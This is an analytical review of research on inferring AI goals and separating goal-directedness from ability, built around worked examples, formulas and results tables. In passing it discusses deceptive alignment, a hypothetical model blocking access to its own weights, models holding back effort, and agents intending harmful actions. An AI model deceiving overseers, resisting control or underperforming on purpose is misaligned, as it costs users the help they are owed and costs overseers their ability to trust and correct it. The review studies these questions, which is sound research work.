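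This part of the argument is weaker. A complicated mechanism can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, and physicists keep looking for the laws of nature even though a bare list of events would contain less information. Perhaps the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour would use their real desires and biases. In that case the true pair would be roughly as simple as the degenerate ones, but its negative would still be about as simple too.

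When an agent fails at a task, all of its behaviour may be consistent with both "it could not" and "it did not want to". An incompetent planner with the intended reward function can produce the same policy as a competent planner with a different one. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption* and compare their result to Hume's point that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is".

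### Goals as a means of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way to attribute goals to something without claiming to have found a hidden fact about it. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The attribution is justified if it predicts well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. We can use this belief to predict what bears will do as the climate changes without having to find it in the bear's brain. Koch and colleagues used a similar rule for their game-playing agents.

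The intentional stance avoids the problem with the tea drinker by assuming that the agent plans rationally, which means it must prefer tea. This assumption is sensible for a system that mostly succeeds at something, but less helpful for one that fails in a regular way, because a regular failure looks just like a preference.

Bellot and colleagues ask how good such predictions can be even for a rational agent. They suppose that an AI maximizes expected utility and knows the effect of each decision in its training environment. An observer knows the AI's utility function but not its *world model*, its picture of what causes what.

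Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, there are five equally common types of patient, and A works for two of them and B for three. Two of the five types have high blood pressure, and A helps one of these while B helps both. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at the level of those two types. The training data don't show how the other three types would respond to A or B at that level.

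If the AI believes that B would then work for two of these three types and A for none, it expects B to succeed in 80% of patients and A in 20%. If it believes that A would work for all three and B for none, it expects A to succeed in 80% and B in 40%. Both beliefs are consistent with everything in training, but they lead to opposite treatments.

To be sure that the AI won't choose A, the observer has to show that B at its worst beats A at its best. At its worst, B fails for all three unseen types and succeeds in 40% of patients. At its best, A works for all three and succeeds in 80%. The difference is

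0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

The corresponding figure for ruling out B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. A treatment can be excluded only if its figure is positive, so the observer can exclude neither. Bellot and colleagues prove that the test is exact for changes like this one, which set a variable to a known value, meaning that whenever the test fails to exclude a decision, some world model fits the data and makes that decision the best one.

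Predictions improve if the new circumstances were common in training, because fewer cases are then unseen, or if the observer has watched the AI in several environments. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no record of its past behaviour can rule out any decision.

The result most relevant to inner alignment drops the assumption that the observer knows the AI's utility. Suppose the AI has learned its own notion of health, which only correlates with the biomarker its developers measure. If the observer knows nothing about the correlation, they can't infer anything about what the AI will do outside training. If the AI's notion agrees with the biomarker at least 90% of the time when the biomarker indicates health, the two figures become −0.64 and −0.82. These limits are looser than before but still somewhat informative, and the 90% agreement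 only has to hold in training.

It's usually reasonable to assume some correlation between a system's goal and the reward it was trained on, because a system with an unrelated goal would probably have scored badly. Deceptive alignment is a worrying exception, because a system that scores well in order to protect its goal could have almost any goal.

These results add lack of knowledge to the possible explanations of a failure. The tea drinker might love coffee, plan perfectly, and mistakenly believe that the cup contains coffee.

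### What further evidence adds

Researchers can add assumptions about rationality. The most common is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. Random slips then average out, but somebody who makes the same mistake every day will seem to like the result. Other methods allow for particular biases, such as caring too little about the future, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. These methods work to the extent that the researcher has thought of the right biases.

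People disagree about how many assumptions are needed to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader argued that a few obvious ones would do. He had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, which counts against the reward function that reverses his real preferences. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that many others are simpler than the true one, so adding enough constraints to exclude them amounts to writing the true one by hand. Even a mild assumption can lead to a false conclusion. If a program assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want, and their actions are in fact making some disaster more likely, it may conclude that they want the disaster.

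Armstrong seems right that a few constraints won't pin down everything a person values. But safety researchers often ask a narrower question, such as whether an agent is trying to reach the coin or the end of the level, and a few constraints may be enough to answer that. The source of the constraints is a more serious problem. People often agree about each other's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Those assumptions may not suit a language model, whose mistakes can be quite unlike ours.

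Experiments that change the environment can separate goals that previously led to the same behaviour. Moving the coin did this in CoinRun, and swapping the cups would show whether the tea drinker was taking whatever was on the left. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, this works only if the agent can observe its whole situation, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and if the experimenter can design the environments. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

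Researchers asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way through a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have a weak goal of collecting keys, or it may have trouble ignoring something that looks important. Testing it on more grids could show when this happens, but would help explain why only if we already had some idea of what a mistake by this model looks like. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a policy already specifies what an agent does in every environment, so observing the agent in new environments can never distinguish one that likes tea from one that likes coffee but defeats itself by choosing tea.

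Fine-tuning changes the agent itself. If a model does a task well after a small amount of extra training, it probably had most of the skill already, which is evidence that inability did not cause its earlier failure. This inference assumes that the training brought out the skill rather than taught it. It also doesn't show what the model wanted before the training. A tea drinker that learns to take coffee after one lesson was evidently able to take coffee before, but it could have been choosing tea out of either preference or habit.

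Looking inside a system can provide information that no record of its behaviour contains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob can hold except four tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls rather than folds. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by losing. One possible algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above 50%. Another estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below 50%. Both make the same move, but anyone who read the code could tell whether Alice was trying to win or lose.

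They would know this only if the variable called "probability of winning" really represented the probability of winning. In a brain or a neural network, the variables have no names, and researchers have to work out what each one represents. The researchers who ran the key experiment, for instance, trained probes to decode the model's own position and the goal's location from its internal activity. Being able to decode the goal's location does not show that the model wants to go there.

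Sometimes even a system's full code, with labels, doesn't show what it wants. Armstrong describes an agent programmed only to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. One can say that the agent wants to press the first button and that the switch is like coercive brain surgery. One can equally say that it wants to press the second and that the switch frees it from an obligation, or that the switch changes which button it enjoys. The agent is so simple that there may be nothing more to find out. An agent that compares options and predicts their results, as Alice does, gives an observer more evidence of what it wants.

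### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internals. Their main conceptual argument concerns *granularity*, or how finely a goal is described. When a mouse runs through a maze towards a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. If a goal is a list of conditions that the world has to satisfy, one can always add another condition, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit the longer list just as well. Similarly, a tennis player who wants to win can play a match in exactly the same way as one who wants to win by a certain margin.

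Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves the problem of identifying its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a pattern found in one need not mean anything in another. A goal may also depend on something outside the agent. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the model researchers chose to describe it, not a property of the system itself. They think this follows from Dennett's view, since several descriptions of an agent's goals can be equally valid if they predict its behaviour equally well.

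Experiments can resolve much of the granularity problem. An experimenter can replace the piece of cheese and see whether the mouse goes after the new one, feed the mouse first and see whether it still goes after the cheese, or put something yellow and inedible in the maze. This makes the problem milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because if two goals predict different behaviour in some condition, testing the mouse in that condition can tell them apart, given ordinary assumptions about what mice can do. But the list of possible conditions never ends, so "the mouse wants cheese" has to mean that wanting cheese predicted the mouse's behaviour better than the other goals someone tested.

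The general thesis seems too strong, because a measurement can depend on a choice of framework and still have a correct answer once the choice is made. A train's speed, for example, depends on what it is measured against, but everyone who measures it against the same thing should get the same answer. There is an exact rule for converting a speed from one reference point to another, but no such rule exists for goals, so two teams that start from different lists of candidate goals may be unable to reconcile their results. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

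Developers can often manage with a rough description of a system's goals. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that might try to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. Its operators would want to know whether it will block them, but they would need to know whether it values its weights, its independence or finishing its current task only if these goals would lead it to act differently later. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying such behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents, without first deciding what the agents want. They acknowledge that the ways people use AI agents keep changing, so a simulation can become outdated. A simulation also produces only more behaviour, which, by Bellot and colleagues' results, is little help in predicting what a system will do after its circumstances change in ways nobody can specify.

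## Measures of goal-directedness and how they handle ability

Several research groups have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, though people dispute whether any such measure can be objective. Consider two imaginary mice that each go the right way toward a piece of cheese 60% of the time. One badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell, while the other smells perfectly well but is only mildly interested. If a measure gives the keen mouse a low score because of its poor sense of smell, then using that measure to test whether larger AI models are more goal-directed will partly test whether they are more capable.

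### Goal-seeker or mechanism

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts what something will do from how it works. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between them into a calculation. Newton's laws are the easier description of a falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play well even without the program's search. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By this test, a system can count as an agent without being an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues'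 sense.

Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* if they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if they describe it by a goal. They work out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description, averaged over many possible devices (M_d) and many possible agents (M_g). If both kinds are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

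They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device looks up its next move using only its last move and what is in the square ahead. An agent heads for one of the balloons with an error rate of ε, so it takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. The observer doesn't need to know ε, because the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. The table gives each description's misfit, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the behaviour, so a lower number means a better fit.

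| Behaviour of the triangle | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | More probable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

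A weak but willing agent can therefore do well on this measure. The triangle that took 66 steps is about 98,000 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The odds for the triangle that went straight to its balloon are only about 940 to 1, because its path was short and a simple device could have produced it fairly easily. The calculation measures the observer's confidence that there is a goal, not the strength of the goal, and that confidence tends to grow with the amount of behaviour observed. The difference in odds therefore doesn't mean that the slow triangle was a hundred times more goal-directed.

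The calculation allows for only some kinds of weakness. It models agents as making mistakes at random, so it can't represent an agent that fails in a regular way. Suppose a robot wants to reach a balloon but can't see past the next square, and so turns right whenever it meets a wall. It would probably be classified as a device, as a wall-following triangle was in the experiment. An agent that makes mistakes often enough also becomes hard to distinguish from one that moves at random. The best description of the randomly moving triangle as an agent had an error rate of about 0.6.

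In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. A device fitted this path better than an agent with a single fixed goal, with a misfit of 64.49 against 92.14. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal occasionally, the agent's misfit fell to 30.30, making it the better fit. Whether the same path showed a goal therefore depended on which imperfections they allowed an agent to have. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

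The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If they include every possible computer program, one of them will compute what an agent would do. The best device description is then at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's creature of habit is always almost as simple as the true explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest favouring programs that run fast, which greatly weakens this effect.

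### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Under their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to bring about that outcome.

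To make predictions from a goal, they need a model of how an agent with that goal behaves. They don't want to assume that it behaves perfectly, so they build a whole family of models, one for each average level of success that is possible. Each model is the most random policy that achieves its level of success, and so assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. In the simplest case, the models differ only in a number β, which expresses how reliably the agent picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity it always chooses the best option. MEG takes the model that predicts the system best and compares it with random guessing:

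MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(choice | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the model, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all the decisions the system makes.

In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor observes whether there is cheese to its left or its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model says that the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

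e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

This equals 0.8 when β = log 2, so that model fits best. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

By the same calculation, a mouse that goes the right way 60% of the time scores only 0.02, whether it is keen but has a poor nose or has a good nose but is indifferent. MacDermott and colleagues designed the family of models to cover "all levels of competence", and it does in the sense that a clumsy agent can still score above zero. But the score falls as the agent gets clumsier. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid without being blown over a cliff. As the researchers made it take random actions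 more often, its MEG fell towards zero.

A perfect agent can also score low if its task is easy. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best possible policy scored lower because more policies would do well by accident. Larger problems allow higher scores. Ten successive choices among four options allow a score of up to 10 × log 4, or about 13.9, so one can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes.

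An agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably reaches it, since its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such agents a negative score. Reliably avoiding the cheese takes as much skill at locating it as reliably reaching it does, so a high score does show that a system can influence the outcome.

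MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence that a system has a goal, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence depends on which outcomes people think to include. If the system's own actions count as outcomes, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because its actions can always be explained as its goal. The evidence also depends on the situations in which people observe the system. As long as the coin in CoinRun sits at the end of the level, the goal of getting the coin predicts the agent's moves about as well as the goal of reaching the end, so a high MEG for the coin would be misleading. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after the situation changes, but they leave this to future work.

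Rajcic and Søgaard put three variations on the mouse example to the definition:

- There is no cheese in the grid. No route is better than any other, so one can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is walking about at random.
- A stone that craves cheese takes the place of the mouse. It can't move, so the best it can do is the same as what it would do at random.
- A black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

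They conclude that the definition is too permissive unless someone qualifies it, because any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

The formula doesn't have this consequence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero if a system's decisions can't affect the utility, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example. They are less sure about the black hole, since one could model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. But the score should be zero in that case too. If every choice has the same utility, only one level of success is possible, and the most random policy that achieves it is to choose at random. The model then predicts the mouse no better than random guessing.

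Their objection does show that a score of zero means little. As they point out in a footnote, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in a grid without cheese, so a starving mouse and a well-fed one would both score zero there. The stone is an extreme version of the keen mouse with a poor nose. However much it wanted the cheese, it would score zero because it can't do anything to get it.

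### Dividing ability out

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including both of those above, fail to separate goal-directedness from capability. This is fair to MEG but less so to *Agents and Devices*, in which a slow traveller can still be an agent with near certainty. Their own definition of goal-directedness is a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They compare what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it made full use of its ability:

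GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return)

The return is the total reward for the task. A model that performs at chance gets a GD of 0, and one that does as well as its ability allows gets 1. A negative GD means the model does worse than chance, and a GD above 1 means the estimate of its ability is too low.

Suppose that the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks, and take some invented numbers. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. A certain model would average 17.25 cm if it used its ability fully, but its towers in fact average 16.5 cm. Then

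GD = (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.25 − 15.0) = 1.5 / 2.25 = 0.67

A second model is worse at measuring, so its towers could average at most 16.2 cm, and they do average 16.2 cm (also invented). Its GD is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1, the highest possible score, because it fully uses its limited ability, even though its towers are lower than the first model's.

The hard part is finding out what a model would achieve if it fully used its ability. Everitt and colleagues do this by splitting a task into subtasks and testing each separately. In the tower task, which they call Information Gathering, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall and the model can measure them as often as it likes. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or about 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block. Averaging four readings would halve this error. The prompt tells the model that readings are noisy and that it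 can repeat them.

The subtask is to estimate the height of a single block, and the researchers record the error in each estimate. They then simulate a builder with the same measuring ability. They take the true heights from a run of the full task, add to each an error drawn at random from the model's subtask results, pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record the tower's true height. The average over 10,000 simulations is the return with full use of ability.

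The other three tasks work in a similar way. In Cognitive Effort, the model is told the blocks' heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. It has to think of the 15 ways to divide five blocks, work out the tower heights for each and choose the best, and each of these steps is a separate subtask. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers step by step, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

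The team tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks. Most models failed to use their full ability on at least some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the shortfall was too small to be certain.

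All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and remarked that it should probably take several measurements of each, but didn't. Fewer measurements don't always mean less effort. In another run, the same model measured every block once, saw which two were probably tallest, and measured only those two again. It built the best tower with ten measurements, and measuring the short blocks again would not have helped. The GD formula allows for this because it depends on the tower's height, not the number of measurements. Still, most models that measured less built worse towers.

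The scores differed from performance, as one would hope. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built about as well in the full task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building in isolation but did no better than the others in the full task, so their GD was lower despite their greater building ability.

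The ranking of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks and similar on two other tests of persistence. In one test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The Gemini models didn't fit the usual ranking on this test. The other test counted how many measurements a model took when estimating a single block, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash was out of place. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count can result from that instead of persistence.

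Everitt and colleagues also used prompts to try to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring ability would have allowed.

### What the ratio assumes

A model may do worse in a long task because it handles long texts badly, and its low GD would then reflect a lack of ability. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the original task. The models generally did better this way than when they organized the work themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, so difficulty with long texts may explain more of its low scores. The team didn't run this check on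 the GPT or Claude models.

The method also relies on models knowing how to combine the subtasks, a planning ability that no subtask tests. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always seem to have known how, but in three of the four tasks some of them needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best one. The researchers left out runs that a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, and models that failed to understand a task. This seems sensible, but the scores are therefore little guide to how the least capable models behave.

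A more serious assumption is that models try harder on the subtasks than on the full task. If the model with the invented tower heights had also been careless when it estimated single blocks, the researchers might have put its full ability at 16.5 cm instead of 17.25. Its GD would then have been 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, and the score would not have reflected its carelessness. The researchers argue that their results support the assumption, because otherwise the models would have appeared fully goal-directed. Their results show that the models held back more on the full tasks than on the subtasks, but the models may have held back on both. A GD of 1 is therefore weaker evidence of full goal-directedness than a GD below 1 is of its absence. The researchers also note that a model may appear fully goal-directed under one way of splitting a task but not under another.

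Finally, Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, not goals it acquired in training. A model trained to keep its answers short or finish tasks quickly might build poor towers because it pursues that goal very consistently. A low GD can therefore mean that a model is barely pursuing any goal or that it is pursuing a different one.

This limits what GD can show about inner alignment. If the red-seeking agent in the maze example were known to be able to reach the blue doors, its GD for reaching them would be around zero. This would correctly show that the agent wasn't using its skill for the intended purpose, but not that it was using all of that skill to reach red objects. Conversely, a deceptively aligned model that did its best on every task would have a GD of 1.

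Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle the stone and the black hole, since it accounts for how little the agent can do. It would leave GD undefined for them. The stone does exactly as well as it would at random, which is also the best its ability allows, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. An undefined score seems better than a score of zero, because nobody can tell from watching a stone whether it wants cheese.

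### Errors that follow from a false belief

A model can also pursue the right goal with its full ability and fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In the balloon experiments, every hypothetical agent knew the whole map, so a move based on a wrong belief about where the walls were would have counted as a slip. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal and colleagues) tries to find out what the agent believes and judges its moves by those beliefs.

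This is the study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, sometimes fetched a useless key. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers varied the grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open grids with no inner walls to complete mazes, and measured the share of the model's moves that were optimal. This share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference.

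As a measure of goal-directedness, the share of optimal moves has the same problem as MEG. The model was presumably just as goal-directed in a maze as in an open grid, but the goal was harder to reach in the maze.

The experiments with keys are similarly ambiguous. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When two routes were equally short and only one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. This added no steps, so it may have been a harmless preference, although the model reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt.

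The researchers trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model represents each square of the grid as a wall, an open square, the goal or its own position. Together these predictions form a map. The maps were right about roughly 70% of squares, but they often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and showed walls poorly. On the largest grids, the probe's top prediction for the goal was still less than two squares from its true position on average.

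The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. If the model places the goal one column too far to the left and steps left when it should go up, it is pursuing the goal sensibly but has a false belief about the goal's location. It would be a mistake to count this error as evidence that the model lacks the goal, because a more accurate map would correct the error without changing the goal.

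These numbers are less conclusive than they look. There are only four possible moves, so some wrong moves will match a wrong map by coincidence. The model's moves also agreed with the real grid more often (about 87%) than with the decoded map (82.5%). We would expect the reverse if the probe had read the model's beliefs correctly and the model had acted on them. The researchers attribute this gap to reducing each blurred patch to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the maps accounted for more of its moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

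In the mazes, only 37.4% of the wrong moves were correct according to the decoded map. The probe was bad at finding walls, which matter most in a maze, so the low figure might reflect the probe's errors rather than the model's goals. It is also unclear whether the model uses the map the probe decodes. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had read the maps, its choice of move didn't change. The choice changed only when they altered all layers at once, either in the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the model's answer.

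There was also some sign of planning. A second probe predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. Just after the model finished its written reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did much worse on whole sequences, with a best result of 7.3% for five moves in a row, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to contain something like a plan, but this doesn't show how strongly it is committed to its goal.

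### Intention and effort in newer models

Another way to credit a weak but willing agent is to score what it attempts separately from what it completes. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, did this with nine models that operate a computer for a user. They wrote 90 tasks that an agent shouldn't carry out as instructed, such as posting the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. A language model judge read each agent's reasoning and actions, then decided separately whether the agent had intended the undesirable action and whether it had fully carried that action out.

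| Model | Intended the action | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |

The small Llama model had the second-highest rate of intention of the nine models, but it would have ranked as the safest if judged by completed actions alone. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that the small models seem safer only because they are less capable.

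The scores for intention may partly reflect inability. A model that doesn't recognize a threat in a file will post it, and the judge may score this the same as when a model recognizes the threat and posts it anyway. The judge's verdicts matched human opinion in 93.75% of the runs checked, but only 48 were checked, all of them by GPT-4.1. The agreement may not extend to the muddled reasoning of a much smaller model.

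Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5. They didn't calculate GD, but their experiment bears on whether models hold back effort and whether anything besides the goal in the prompt can motivate them, two questions from the block-stacking study. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94.4% of further choices.

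They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, as entries in a competition. They told the models in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In some prompts this was an outcome the model had ranked high, and in others one it had ranked low. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for, and preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

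When Zhou and Ackerman added a reminder that the competition was important and that the model needed to do well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. The effect was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Newer models thus seem to hold back some effort by default, as the block-stacking models did, and to use at least part of it when asked directly. Some of the improvement may only be length, since the incident reports grew by about 66 words and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. The study also doesn't estimate the best each model could have done, so we can't tell how much effort it still held back.

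A model's ranking of outcomes therefore needn't be a learned objective. It may just be a consistent way of answering questions about outcomes. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, in which case they could have cared about the outcomes and still had no reason to write a better essay. Either way, the promised outcomes didn't lead the models to make an effort they had been shown to be capable of.

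## Testing whether a model could have done what was asked

If a reminder that a competition is important leads a model to write a better essay, the model must have been able to write that essay without the reminder. OpenAI researchers had used the same kind of comparison a few years earlier to define misalignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which presented Codex, a family of language models that write computer programs. They call a model misaligned if it can do what the user wants but doesn't, and incompetent if it can't.

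An appendix makes this more precise. A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both

(a) outputting A instead, and

(b) telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Condition (b) excludes misunderstandings. A model that can write French isn't misaligned if it answers an English question in English when nothing in the prompt shows that the user wanted French.

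A model can be capable of a task even if it doesn't show the skill in normal use. Chen and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for capability. The first is that researchers can get the model to do the task with a different prompt, with fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, or with direct changes to the network, as long as these draw on a skill the model already has. The second is that the model can do another task that requires the same skill. They mention in a footnote that the definition has problems they have no room to discuss.

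A model doesn't need intentions to meet this definition. Chen and colleagues think it's unclear whether Codex has any, though they find it more natural to describe Codex as "trying" to continue its prompt than as "trying" to help.

### Buggy code in the prompt

OpenAI trained Codex, a language model, to predict the next piece of text in public code from GitHub. In such code, bugs tend to follow other bugs, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out. A good predictor should therefore write worse code after bad code, even if it could write better.

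To test this, Chen and colleagues used 158 short programming problems, each with a description and a set of tests. They wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. One problem asks for a function that lists the planets between two given planets. The wrong solution assumes that the planet nearer the Sun comes first, so it works for Mercury and Uranus but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, when it should return Venus. Each prompt contained three solved problems, with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong, followed by a new problem for Codex to solve. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

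Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the instruction helped only a little. It also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Chen and colleagues found that the gap in performance between buggy and correct examples grew with model size. They predicted that this misalignment would persist, and perhaps get worse, if developers scaled up data, parameters and training time. But as *Inverse Scaling* notes, the larger models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than the smaller models did, even though they fell further short of what they could do.

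Some of the widening may occur simply because larger models solve more problems overall. Suppose a small model solves 10% of the problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 50% and 40%. Each loses a fifth of its successes, but the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10. The definition of misalignment has a similar effect. A model that can't write correct code doesn't count as misaligned when it writes buggy code. If it gains that ability, it counts as misaligned even if its output stays the same.

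Later studies found larger drops in different tests. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on finishing half-written functions. Four models with between 350 million and 6 billion parameters solved 41.1–54.9% of the problems on the first attempt when the half-written code was sound, but only 0.5–3.1% when it contained a potential bug. They solved 3.9–9.3% with no starting code, so they did worse with the faulty code than without any. This shows that the models could solve some of these problems from scratch, but not that they could have completed the faulty function correctly. Working around someone else's mistake is a separate skill, and good code contains few examples of it.

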